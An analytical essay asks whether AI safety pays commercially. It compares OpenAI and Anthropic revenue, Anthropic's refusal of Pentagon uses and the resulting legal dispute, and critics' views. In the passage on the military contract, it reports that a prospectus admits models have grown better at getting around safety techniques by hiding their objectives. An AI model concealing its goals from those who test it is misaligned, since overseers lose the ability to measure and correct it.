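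If safety sells, safer AI companies should grow faster than others. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) puts OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged from two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below the company's internal target. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year. Someone who regards Anthropic as safer could take this as evidence that safety sells.

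The same person would have reached the opposite conclusion a few months earlier. During the third quarter, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and delayed its next models, yet Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic was struggling, not OpenAI. OpenAI's revenue stalled later, after customers showed little enthusiasm for GPT-6.2. Both companies' sales seem to depend heavily on how good their latest model is, as Alcoa's profits depended on the price of aluminium.

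It isn't even clear which company was more careful. In early September, OpenAI warned customers about interruptions from Astra's safeguards, while Anthropic promoted new models that would interrupt people less often, with 85 percent fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and, for some users, about 60 percent fewer on cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) contrasted the two approaches and noted that Anthropic was close to publishing its prospectus.

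Anthropic could reduce interventions without weakening protection. If 900 out of every 1,000 interventions were false alarms, it could remove 850 of those and still stop every dangerous request it stopped before. An outsider can't tell from the total whether the company improved its filters or relaxed them, but it evidently thought customers wanted to hear about fewer interruptions. Competing to interrupt customers less could lead to better filters, but also to filters that let more dangerous requests through.

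Independent safety grades would avoid relying on the companies' own descriptions, but there are too few companies for the grades to settle much. With three leading developers, the rankings for safety and growth would match exactly one time in six by chance. With five, the correlation between grades and growth would have to be above 0.88 to be statistically significant by the usual standard. Tracking the same five for more years would add less information than it seems to, because a company's grade and the other things that set it apart probably change slowly.

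Including smaller developers would add companies to the comparison but make them less alike. A Chinese company that gives its models away differs from Anthropic in price, chips, customers and government, as well as in safety. Even if safety investment correlated perfectly with commercial success, good management could be the cause of both.

### The Pentagon dispute

In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for every lawful purpose. It objected in particular to mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said in February that he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a "supply-chain risk".

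Anthropic sued, and in August a federal district court largely sided with it, ruling that the government had retaliated against the company and violated its right to free speech. But in September a divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. According to Nolan's article on the prospectus, the company warned that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the case ends. Customers might delay purchases, decide against them or demand extra protection in their contracts.

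This looks like a natural experiment, since a sudden event heavily penalised a decision that Anthropic presented as a matter of safety. If refusing had been very bad for business, sales should have suffered, but they rose. Annualised revenue grew by about 14 percent a month between July 2025 and January 2026. According to The Next Web, Anthropic then told investors to expect more than $50 billion by the end of July 2026, which implies growth of about 33 percent a month.

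But the acceleration doesn't show that the refusal attracted customers, because too much else was happening. Anthropic weakened its policy on pausing development in the same month. The refusal may have made the company look more principled and the policy change less so, and the revenue figures show only their combined effect on sales. In April, the company announced Mythos Preview, which it described as too dangerous to release publicly, and in June it released Fable 5. Any of these could have brought in more money than the dispute cost.

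Anthropic could also have lost substantial revenue despite its growth. Its second-quarter revenue was $11.6 billion. If it would have been $12.6 billion without the dispute, Anthropic lost $1 billion in three months, which nobody could tell from the total. Customers could also have reacted strongly without changing the total, if some companies left to avoid trouble with the government and an equal number of admirers signed up.

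The refusal is also not a natural experiment, because Anthropic chose it, and a company willing to fight the US government probably differs from its rivals in other ways. Anthropic did not choose the government's response, but that response brought lawsuits, publicity and political hostility along with the lost business. Nobody can say how much safer the refusal made anything, so dividing the change in revenue by the change in safety would be meaningless.

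Anthropic's own sales records would provide a better test. Defence contractors have more reason to worry about the designation than, say, a European retailer. If the designation hurt, Anthropic's sales to contractors should have fallen behind its other sales after February, recovered somewhat after the August ruling and weakened again after the September one. This comparison would remove the effect of new models, which both groups could buy. However, it would measure only the sales lost because of the designation, not how many people the refusal impressed.

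Investors' reactions could provide another test, since the shares now trade publicly and did not when the earlier rulings came out. If the full appeals court rules on the designation, the change in the share price that day will reflect what investors think the ruling is worth. At a company value of $1.3 trillion, even a 1 percent change would be $13 billion. But a stock that rose 15.9 percent in a single day in November can easily move 1 percent for no reason, so only a very large effect would stand out.

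Even if the refusal turned out to be profitable, that would be little evidence that alignment research pays, because research on hidden goals doesn't send customers the kind of signal the refusal did. Everyone could see what Anthropic had refused to do and that the government had punished it. Economists call this a costly signal, which is believable because a company that cared only about money would have been less willing to send it. A customer who dislikes surveillance could reward Anthropic the same day.

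Refusing a military contract also concerned what customers may do with a model, and doesn't help make the model itself work as intended. Anthropic admits in the prospectus that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that it may become less able to measure their alignment as a result.

### What a reputation for safety buys

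Ben Thompson, who writes about the technology business, offers an explanation of Anthropic's success that doesn't depend on customers caring about safety. He argues that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to pursue its business interests aggressively, and even to challenge the government. Thompson sympathises with cynics who ask why Anthropic would release Fable so soon after describing Mythos as too dangerous for the public, but he finds the decision understandable. Developers lose billions building models that cheaper rivals soon imitate, so they have to turn each lead into a lasting business.

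Concern about safety could plausibly help a company make money, because people who think the world will be safer if their company leads will work very hard to keep it in the lead, and can sell a powerful model with a clear conscience. Anthropic's supporters can add that it has used its position to do things purely commercial rivals did not, such as refusing the Pentagon. They can also cite its argument against pausing alone.

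But on Thompson's account, the profit comes from believing in safety, and that belief can be profitable even if the company spends little on safety. Someone who is sure that Anthropic's success is good for the world has a reason to approve almost any decision that makes Anthropic more successful, including cutting a test short. If Thompson is right, rivals who want to copy Anthropic's results would have reason to strengthen their employees' sense of mission, but no particular reason to hire more alignment researchers.

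The critics' best argument is that a reputation for safety could make the world less safe. It helps Anthropic attract researchers and money, which the company uses to build more capable systems. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. According to Rijo, Anthropic added in the amended version that it "may imminently" reach the point that its own safety policy defines as dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. If that kind of progress is the main danger, customers who choose Anthropic for its safety are helping to fund it.

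Several people who know the field well hold this view. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said the company was being reckless and joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on the day of the flotation. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Adler now helps run an organisation that sets safety standards for AI companies, and the researchers he knows aren't a random sample. But his remark shows that experts disagree about whether Anthropic is a safe company, so its revenue can hardly prove that safe companies do well.

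The critics' argument depends on what would happen if Anthropic did less. If its customers and researchers would move to a less careful developer, the danger might arrive just as soon, with fewer precautions. If Anthropic is speeding up the whole industry, by forcing rivals to keep pace and showing investors how much money they can make, its precautions have to make up for the time everyone loses to prepare. We can't tell which is true from Anthropic's revenue, which would be equally high in either case.

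The coming threshold in Anthropic's safety policy may be more informative than the company's sales have been, because meeting the policy's requirements could be expensive. Outside shareholders can't outvote the founders, so accepting a long delay would show how much the founders were willing to give up. The change in revenue afterwards would give a first estimate of what customers thought of the delay.
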